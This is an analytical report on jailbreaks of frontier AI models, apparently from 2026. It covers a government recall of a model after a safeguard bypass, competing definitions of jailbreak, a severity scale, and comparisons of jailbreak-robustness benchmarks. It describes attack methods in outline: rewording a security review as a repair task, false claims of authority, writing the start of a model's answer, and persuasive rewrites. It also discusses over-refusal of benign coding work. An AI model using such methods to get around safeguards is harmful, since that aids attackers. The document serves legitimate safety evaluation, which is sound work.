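Anthropic's own documents offer some support for the order. The company had kept models of this class from the general public until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. If someone had found an easy way past them, the main condition for releasing Fable no longer held. Officials also couldn't know within a few days how widely the method would work, and waiting to find out might have been harmful. This reasoning is weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied to selected organisations with the cyber safeguards already lifted, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing they didn't already have.

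Some people doubted that the jailbreak was the real reason for the order. CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner, who pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic and its willingness to weaken other export controls. In an Axios report quoted by Willison, an anonymous source close to the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough to settle the matter. Neither comment proves a political motive, but the second suggests that the dispute wasn't only about a technical flaw.

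Anthropic complied but objected. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument is hard to fault, because testers regularly find narrow jailbreaks for every major model. Hall counted far more jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout, than on Fable 5.

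### What the Amazon researchers found

The report behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Most of what is publicly known about the report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

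According to Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave several models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but repaired it when asked. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested whether the repairs worked. The safeguards had relied on the user's description to recognise a security task, but repairing a flaw requires finding it first.

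Calling this a bypass makes sense from the Amazon researchers' point of view, because Fable refused a task and then did much of the same work when they described it differently. This nearly fits the formal definition of a jailbreak that Xu and colleagues use, in which an attacker rewrites a harmful request and gets an answer that fulfils the original intent. That definition requires the request to be harmful, however, and Moussouris argues that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, so the researchers had got around an unnecessary refusal. She thinks no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

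Accounts also differ on what Fable produced. On June 12, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing repairs. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a common way to test a repair is to try the attack it is meant to stop. But such a script is more useful to an attacker than a list of flaws, at least until everyone has installed the repair.

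Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company reports that models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. It also tested eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results weren't dangerous, but weaker evidence that their method wasn't. Tests on known and planted flaws can show that a safeguard failed, but not what Fable would have found in code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model could detect. If the method also worked on such code, it would have given attackers some of the ability that the safeguards were built to withhold. Anthropic says that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published a test of the method on harder code.

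### Any answer, a reusable method, or real help

The parties were using at least three standards. Under the loosest standard, a model has been jailbroken if anyone gets an answer its safeguards should have blocked. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) seems to use this one. A stricter standard requires a method that works on many different tasks. The strictest also requires that the answer give an attacker something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The table applies all three to the known cases.

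| Case | Got a blocked answer? | Worked across many tasks? | Gave help that weaker models couldn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, before launch | Yes | On single questions, but not reliably on long attacks | Not reported |
| Pliny's June post | Disputed | Not shown | No, according to Anthropic |
| Amazon report | Yes, though possibly a harmless one | Not shown | No, according to Anthropic's tests |
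| 0DIN's private catalogue (Hall) | Yes, with 11 methods | Not reported | Not reported |

Each standard suits a different purpose. A researcher looking for weaknesses should care about any normally blocked answer that gets through, because a small gap can lead to a larger one, as when UK AISI progressed from single questions to longer tasks. A government deciding whether to take a product away from millions of people should care most about how much a jailbreak really helps attackers. Much of the confusion in June came from applying the first standard to a decision that needed the third.

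Outsiders can rarely check the third standard. Anthropic had the Amazon report, Fable's usage records and a copy of the model without safeguards. Pliny had none of these, and Moussouris saw the report only because Anthropic chose to share it.

### How universal is universal?

The main testers define "universal jailbreak" differently, though everyone involved would probably have agreed that one was serious. In the documents it published that June, Anthropic described it as a method that unlocks "most or all cyber tasks", "a wide range of cyber capabilities" or "an entire class of harmful behaviors". These descriptions are similar, but none includes a number. Anthropic's earlier bounties were stricter and required detailed answers to every question in a set of eight or ten.

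FAR.AI's leaderboard sets a threshold of more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. UK AISI set no percentage in its findings on Fable, but described whether its method produced single answers, several steps of an attack, or a complete attack.

These differences can change the verdict on the same method. Suppose a jailbreak works on 80% of harmful questions about hacking. FAR.AI would call it universal. In a bounty with eight questions and one try at each, its chance of answering all of them would be only

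$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17,$$

if the results were independent. And a method that answers four questions in five might still almost never get a model through an attack with dozens of steps.

UK AISI's early jailbreak might therefore have counted as universal on single questions by FAR.AI's rule, but UK AISI didn't publish its success rate, so there is no way to tell. At launch, Anthropic said that outside testing organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks", meaning long jobs that the model carries out by itself. Three days later, in its response to the government, it wrote that no testers had found a universal jailbreak, without limiting the claim to long tasks. Anthropic has a good reason to concentrate on long tasks, since it thinks they are what make widespread abuse possible, but its later claim is broader than the evidence it had published.

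### The fix and its price

On June 15, dozens of security experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked on a fix with officials and Amazon. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

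The fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company adds that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure is for one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle variations on it.

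The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but didn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would hurt defenders, and in another post she objected to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". The fix showed that Anthropic could block the technique, which she had doubted, but the extra false alarms are the kind of harm she expected.

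CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) takes this verdict from Anthropic, so it is less independent than a report published by CAISI would be. If Anthropic's account is correct, the verdict is awkward for the government, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and praised safeguards that the Commerce secretary's order had treated as inadequate.

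It isn't clear how much the new classifier influenced the government's decision. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Any of these promises might have mattered more than blocking a technique that, according to Anthropic, had never been dangerous.

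### The safety margin

Anthropic explains the episode in terms of a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still hasn't reached anything dangerous. In the earlier threshold example, this means setting the threshold well below the scores of the worst requests. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable than for any previous model. It believes all the jailbreaks reported by June 30 stayed inside the margin, and calls them minor.

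The idea is sensible, but the more harmless requests a developer blocks, the easier it is to find a "jailbreak" that gets a harmless answer. People may therefore report more jailbreaks of a very strict model than of a lax one, even if the strict model is harder to get dangerous answers from. The Amazon report, for example, could not have been about a model that reviewed code for anyone who asked.

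A developer can also misuse the idea, by deciding after a break that whatever came out was only in the margin. To prevent this, it has to publish the boundaries in advance. Anthropic published detailed ones in July, after the dispute. It sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should always block them.
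- High-risk dual uses include writing exploits and breaking into a network to test it. Security professionals do this work legitimately, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to identify them.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of these, but the safety margin catches a large fraction.
- Benign uses include debugging, repairing known flaws and analysing malware, and any block here is a mistake.

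The Amazon report covers activities in three risk groups. Repairing known flaws is benign, finding flaws is low-risk dual use, and writing an exploit is high-risk. Anthropic says it blocks models from generating exploits automatically. The report's single demonstration, an exploit, was therefore closer to what Anthropic means to prevent than the rest of the report was, even if a much weaker model could have written it.

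### A scale for severity

In the same July post, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic complained that there was no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, or for governments to decide when to step in.

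A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes. Let $g$ be the capability gain, $b$ its breadth, $w$ the ease of weaponisation and $d$ the discoverability. The initial level is

$$\text{CJS} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g = 0, \\ f(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g > 0, \end{cases}$$

where $f$ converts the total into a level. Whoever rates the jailbreak can then raise the level but not lower it. They might do so if the method exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block it.

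The table rates the Amazon bypass on each axis. The ratings are rough, because they depend on second-hand descriptions of the report.

| Axis | What raises the score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Taking an attacker further beyond the tools they already have, including other models | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | Working on more kinds of target or attack | Low, but above zero because it found several flaws |
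| Ease of weaponisation | Needing less skill and effort to turn the method into an attack | Fairly low, because the researchers did several steps by hand |
| Discoverability | Being easier for an attacker to find | Low while the report was private, high once the press had described it |

Since the first score is zero, the bypass is CJS-0 regardless of the others. Someone who thought the exploit demonstration gave attackers even a little extra help would have to count all four scores. The rating would then have risen during June because news coverage made the technique easy to find, even though neither the model nor the method had changed.

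The severity rating therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain, and that score depends on when someone assesses the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

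This makes sense if the goal is to measure harm, since blocking something that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But a developer's jailbreaks then count as less severe whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weak safeguards to excuse its own, and the least careful developer would set the standard.

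The capability axis also gives the most weight to helping experts. A jailbreak that let thousands of beginners carry out attacks that professionals already know how to do might do more damage than one that saved a few professionals some time, but it could score lower. Breadth and ease of weaponisation would make up some of the difference. The scale covers only hacking, so it can't settle the argument over Pliny's answers on chemistry and explosives.

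The rule against lowering a rating should stop a developer from downplaying an embarrassing result. It offers less protection when the rating is first set, because the developer is often best placed to test what weaker models can do. An outside body could repeat those tests if the developer shared the jailbreak.

### What happened afterwards

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable. Anthropic does not appear to have published a final version of the severity scale since July, and no other developer appears to rate its jailbreaks publicly in this way.

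However, Anthropic now uses the wording elsewhere. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, states that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This seems to refer to the top level of the scale, in which case there could still be any number of jailbreaks rated high or below. The claim can't be compared directly with the June claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak might be universal without being critical, or vice versa.

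The September release also changed what counts as a bypass. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for flaws, much as the Amazon researchers had done in June, though exploit writing is still prohibited. Within three months, then, Anthropic allowed much of the behaviour that had led to the export controls. It kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, but it reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch.

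## Do independent tests agree on which models are hardest to break?

Independent tests mostly agree on which models are easy to jailbreak, but not on which is hardest. Several have found Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini models much easier to jailbreak than Claude or OpenAI's main models. Claude is the hardest to jailbreak in some tests and GPT in others, and newer versions don't always resist better than older ones.

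### 1,500 combinations of known tricks

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard measures how well models resist many ready-made attacks. In its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe 67 jailbreak techniques, which they collected mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some wrap a harmful request in a story or document, while others disguise its wording, claim special authority or press for more detail afterwards. The researchers wrote their own versions because developers often block exact copies of well-known prompts.

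These techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500. It tried each one on 8 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on three quarters of the full set in any domain.

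| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The cost is roughly what an attacker would pay in usage fees to try random combinations until one turned out to be universal. If a share $q$ of the combinations are universal and testing each one costs $c$, then

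$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{c}{q}.$$

For Grok 4.5, $q$ was 6.3%, so an attacker would need about 16 tries on average, compared with about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Breaking Gemini took 3.5 times as many tries but cost 4.8 times as much, so the higher cost probably reflects more expensive access as well as stronger safeguards. This reconstruction is rough because FAR.AI also corrects for jailbreaks that largely repeat one another.

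The $14,000 is a different kind of number. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol, so it could only estimate the least that finding one would cost. If 0.3% of random combinations worked on a model, the chance of finding none in 1,000 tries would be

$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05.$$

A test of this size can therefore rule out rates above about 0.3%, but not lower ones. If FAR.AI had run ten times as many attacks and still found nothing, the minimum cost would have been about ten times as high, even though the models were no harder to jailbreak. The minimum cost also can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to jailbreak. Nor can it show that they improved on the previous generation, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either.

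Against the weaker models, the expert's combinations did much better than random ones. About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly did better in the domains where random attacks already worked. Across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the rank correlation between the two success rates was 0.93. So the leaderboard's order seems to hold for both unskilled and skilled attackers, as long as they use fixed attacks.

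FAR.AI probably undercounted universal jailbreaks, because its automated judge missed about 24% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third for every attack, even one that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the threshold for counting as universal. The judge can't have missed that many every time, since ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did count as universal in biology. Still, the missed successes make a count of zero in biology weaker evidence that a model is hard to break.

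FAR.AI tested each model through the developer's own service, with the filters in place. Fable 5 and Sol did well even though FAR.AI ran them in the first round at a medium reasoning setting, which should have made them slightly easier to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues attribute the good results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. That explanation is plausible, but the test didn't measure which layer stopped each attack.

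In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI describes its result as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It held some attacks back and left out adaptive ones. It checked whether the harmful answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. FAR.AI finished testing in mid-July 2026 and promised to add new models as they came out. Newer versions of all four models have since appeared.

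### Fable 5 against Fable 5.1

Claude looked easier to break when the attacks adapted. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, which ranged from malware and weapons to hate speech, copyright infringement and bad medical advice. Another language model wrote the attacks. Five models from different companies judged each apparent success, which counted as a jailbreak only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful.

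Two attacks ran in full against all three models. TAP, an adaptive search, tries several prompts, keeps the promising ones and rewrites them based on the model's replies. PAP rewrites the request once in a persuasive form, without feedback from the model.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, success rate | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewrite, success rate | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
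| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Adaptive search, among attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasive rewrite, among attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 was the hardest to jailbreak on both attacks, and its successor, Fable 5.1, was the easiest. But much of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came from returning nothing to 44% of attempts. Among the attempts that got a reply, it did about as badly as Opus 4.8. Empty replies do protect against attackers, since they contain nothing useful, but they may also mean that more harmless requests are blocked. Fable 5.1 replied more often, which is consistent with Anthropic's report of fewer mistaken blocks.

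Persuasion separated the models much more clearly, even among attempts that got a reply. Franco concludes that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade than Fable 5, but a newer model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks by about the same amount, whereas persuasion's rose far more. This argument isn't fully convincing, because persuasion gets only one try and may depend more on how well the attacker writes. Rerunning the tests on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so.

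The judges' threshold also affects the order. If one or two votes out of five were enough to count an attack as successful, Opus 4.8 would rank as slightly easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 stays hardest at every threshold, so its lead over the other two is the most reliable result.

The models also failed on different subjects, so which Claude is safest depends on the kind of harm. Across both attacks, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware, where the two Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 did so for 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

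These results are compatible with FAR.AI's, even though FAR.AI couldn't break Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 and Franco counts 1,315 successful jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 620 of Fable 5. FAR.AI looked for one fixed attack that worked on most requests in a dangerous domain. Franco's adaptive search wrote new prompts for each request, and any single success counted. Most of Franco's categories also lie outside the areas that Fable's filters cover. In cybersecurity, which the filters do cover, the two attacks together succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.28% of the time. Fixed disguises, such as encodings, worked on at most 0.17% of attempts against either model, though FAR.AI's fixed attacks were more elaborate.

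### Where GPT-5.5 looks weak

F5's monthly index, CASI, disagrees with FAR.AI more directly. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* describes a library of attacks that grows by more than 10,000 prompts a month. Some attacks are meant to elicit output that merely breaks a developer's rules.

F5 Labs gave GPT-5.5 a score of 65.35 in early June 2026 and 78.47 in July, still below an open-weight Qwen model at 81.13. Between those two scores, FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. The results probably differ because OpenAI concentrates its strongest filters on a few severe harms, which make up all of FAR.AI's test but only part of F5's. F5 doesn't break down its scores by type of harm, so outsiders can't check this.

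The two tests agree about Fable 5, which led F5's August table with 98.01. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model, came third with 97.40. On F5's separate score for models working as agents, GPT-5.4 Mini came first that month and Fable 5 wasn't in the top ten, either because it did much worse as an agent or because F5 hadn't tested it.

F5 also probably reused some old scores for agents. Haiku 4.5 had exactly 94.57 in every monthly table from November 2025 to June 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 then led the July table with 98.26 but was missing from the August top ten, where the tenth model scored 83.09. Readers can't tell from the top ten alone whether Sonnet 5 lost more than 15 points or dropped out for another reason.

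### OpenAI tests Claude

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both companies relaxed some of their external filters, so the jailbreak results mainly reflect the models' refusal training. OpenAI (2025) used 60 forbidden questions and about 20 variations of each, including translations, distracting instructions and encodings. It scored each model on the 10% of attempts that produced the most harmful answers.

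Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and all four did much better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But after reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap between Claude and its reasoning models came from mistakes by the automatic judge. The judge tended to mark blunt refusals as successes and tactful redirections, which Claude gave more often, as failures.

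The correction makes the result more credible, since OpenAI gained nothing by shrinking its own lead. Even after the correction, both Claude models were still more likely than o3 to answer a harmful question when someone rephrased it as history. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, a news report on the exchange, says that the GPT models did better, especially o3. That is true of the reasoning models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than Claude. Both companies have since replaced all of these models, so the exchange is now more useful as evidence about judges than about which company to trust.

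### DeepSeek refuses everything until someone attacks it

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. According to Pelrine, the model refused all of them when FAR.AI asked directly, but three attacks got past its safeguards almost every time.

| What the attack exploited | Overall success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a claim that restrictions were off (an existing public jailbreak) | 100% | 15 minutes |
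| Trust in a false claim of authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Being able to write the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so an attacker wouldn't get much worse answers. FAR.AI took advantage of this by using a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

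FAR.AI attacked the model through DeepSeek's official service, so these results don't depend on anyone altering the weights. DeepSeek could add filters to that service, but it can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working.

### The newest models

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public jailbreaking competitions. It uses jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, some in a single message and some over a conversation. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. The tracker reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

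| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent and nobody lost their account, an attacker would need about 50 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once against Astra in chemistry, and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. In biology the numbers are about 24 and 11. OpenAI is still ahead of Google, but these gaps are far smaller than the one FAR.AI found in July. Google may have improved its safeguards, but the two tests also count different things. A model can let through one attempt in 20 without having a universal jailbreak.

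No outside tester appears to have published a comparable result for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who calls it harder to jailbreak than GPT-6.2 Astra is relying on Anthropic's own tests or on results for older Claude models.

Gray Swan also ran a competition from November 16 to 27 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to a range of models. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. Gray Swan keeps the models anonymous in its competitions, so reputations should have had little influence on which ones people attacked.

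Press coverage of the tracker focused on how models behave as agents, which is a separate question from how well they resist jailbreaks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on agent behavior.

### Languages and settings

Even one version of a model can give different results depending on the language of the request. In OpenAI's test, a few translations into less common languages got past o3. The two Claude models resisted some translations into languages such as Guaraní, which is spoken mainly in Paraguay, apparently because they didn't understand the request well. A test only in English could therefore miss a weakness, but a test in many languages could count a model's failure to understand as resistance, as Phare did with some smaller models.

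Reasoning settings also affect how hard a model is to jailbreak, but not always in the same direction. Timm and colleagues expect more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak, because it has more chances to notice a trick. But in one of OpenAI's tests, where the model had to act as a maths tutor and avoid giving away the answer while a user argued for it, Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. Giving away a maths answer does little harm, but real users do argue with models in plain language. A ranking should therefore name the setting as well as the model, since two testers could otherwise report opposite results for the same product.

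### Ten minutes or seven hours

Xander Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Davies calls this "a pretty rough metric", but it has the advantage of testing models against people who adapt their attacks. His December 2025 talk makes three comparisons.

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
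| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Type of harm, on one model | 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) | about 30 |
| Developer, comparing the latest models | 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

In these examples, the type of harm mattered more than the developer, so asking only which company's model is hardest to jailbreak leaves out the more important factor. Davies points out that this also explains some of the contradictory news about jailbreaks.

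The forty-fold improvement could be too high or too low. The team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone spent inventing it. But the team had probably become more skilled by the time it attacked the newer model, in which case the seven hours understate the improvement. Both times also come from a handful of experts with unusual experience, and a beginner might have failed on either model.

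The team eventually broke every system it tried. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar result from a less specialised attacker, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots refused at first, then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. A test that only records whether a model ever gives such help would rank all four equally.

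### Which differences survive a change of test?

The table compares how the tests rank models. The tests have few models in common, so each row includes only the models useful for the comparison.

| Test | What counts as weakness | Order, hardest to break first |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for weapons and hacking | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (tied), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 |
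| Franco, 2026 | Any harmful answer, on many subjects | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5.1 |
| F5 Labs, July 2026 | Common jailbreaks and prompt injections | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | The worst 10% of jailbreak attempts | o3 and o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (close behind), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Gray Swan, November 2026 | Single successes on chemical and biological weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon |

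Google's models have lagged on several different tests. Gemini trailed both Claude and GPT on FAR.AI's leaderboard, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.44 on F5's index in March 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored above 92. Most Google models had also scored well below Claude on Phare. Gray Swan's results suggest that the gap has narrowed with Gemini 4, but it hasn't closed.

DeepSeek's weakness is nearly as consistent. DeepSeek-R1 did badly in the Holistic AI audit and in FORTRESS, and a public jailbreak worked on V4-Pro more than a year later. F5 was the exception, ranking R1 tenth in November 2025 with a score of 72.60. Grok's results are less consistent. FAR.AI and F5 both found its then-current versions weak in July 2026, but F5 later ranked Grok 4.7 near the top of its table. FAR.AI's July results can't be used to confirm or contradict that ranking.

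The order of Claude and GPT varies between tests. Claude leads F5's index, OpenAI's reasoning models had a small lead in OpenAI's own test, and FAR.AI couldn't rank one above the other. The Artificial Analysis index can't settle the question, because models also earn points on it for answering harmless requests.

### Does investment matter more than capability?

Davies argues that robustness has improved because companies worked on it, not simply because models got smarter. He compared models' results in a jailbreaking competition with their scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$).

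Other tests also suggest that general capability doesn't explain how hard a model is to jailbreak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 are very capable and were easy to jailbreak, while the small Claude Haiku 4.5 was near the top of F5's table for months. Comparing a single model's resistance across subjects gives better evidence, because its general capability stays the same. A thirty-fold gap between biological misuse and other harms must come from something else, and companies have put far more effort into protecting against biological misuse. Some of the gap may come from the subject itself, though. A useful answer about a virus needs a lot of correct technical detail, so it may take longer to extract even from a model with no special protection.

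The weak point in Davies's argument is that he measured capability but not investment, and companies rarely publish what they spend. Inferring a large investment from a good result makes the claim circular. It is safer to say that capability alone explains little, and that models with known, dedicated safeguards did well in the areas those safeguards covered.

Capability can also matter indirectly. A filter has to recognize a disguised request before it can block it, and reasoning gives a model more opportunity to apply its rules. In OpenAI's 2025 test, the reasoning models all did better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But the same abilities help attackers, who can use a capable open model to write their jailbreaks, as Franco did.

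Investment also has to address the specific weakness being tested. Among the expert's attacks, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. Adaptive attacks on child safety succeeded less than half as often on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 4.8, and just over half as often as on Fable 5, but persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on either.

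## What evidence should a claim of robustness rest on?

A claim that a model is hard to jailbreak should rest on serious attempts to break a named version of the product. The attackers should be able to adapt their methods, and people should check the judge's verdicts on which attacks succeeded. Developers often offer a large number of failed attempts instead, which is weaker evidence than it looks.

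### A thousand failures

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and all of them fail. As with FAR.AI's random attacks, that rules out only success rates above about 0.3%. In general, if every attempt has the same chance $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others, the 95% upper bound after $n$ failures is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

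The testers can't rule out a success rate of 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts, as many as the testers did, would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

That is close to the worst case. Someone who thought every success rate equally likely before the test would now see a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts, which is still not reassuring. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in a million works, testers would need about three million attempts, all of them failures.

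Real attempts are also rarely independent. FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks used many combinations of disguises and follow-ups, but Timm and colleagues built all of them around 23 core strategies. If the core strategy alone decided whether an attack worked, they would in effect have run 23 trials, and the upper bound would be 12%. The other ingredients matter too, so the right figure is somewhere between 0.3% and 12%. Statisticians have a standard adjustment for this. If attempts come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ attempts are worth about

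$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 attempts are worth 39, and the bound rises to about 7%. Timm and colleagues do correct their cost estimates for near-duplicates, but they measure the overlap among attacks that worked. For a model that nobody broke, there is no such overlap to measure.

The bound also assumes that the last attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at one in 100,000 and doubles after every 100 failures. This attacker would fail 1,000 times in a row about 36% of the time. After those failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 200 attempts would be about 95%. Testers therefore need to let attackers adapt and give them at least as much time as a real attacker would have.

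### When the judge is wrong

Errors by the judge can matter more than the number of attempts. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers, $t$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

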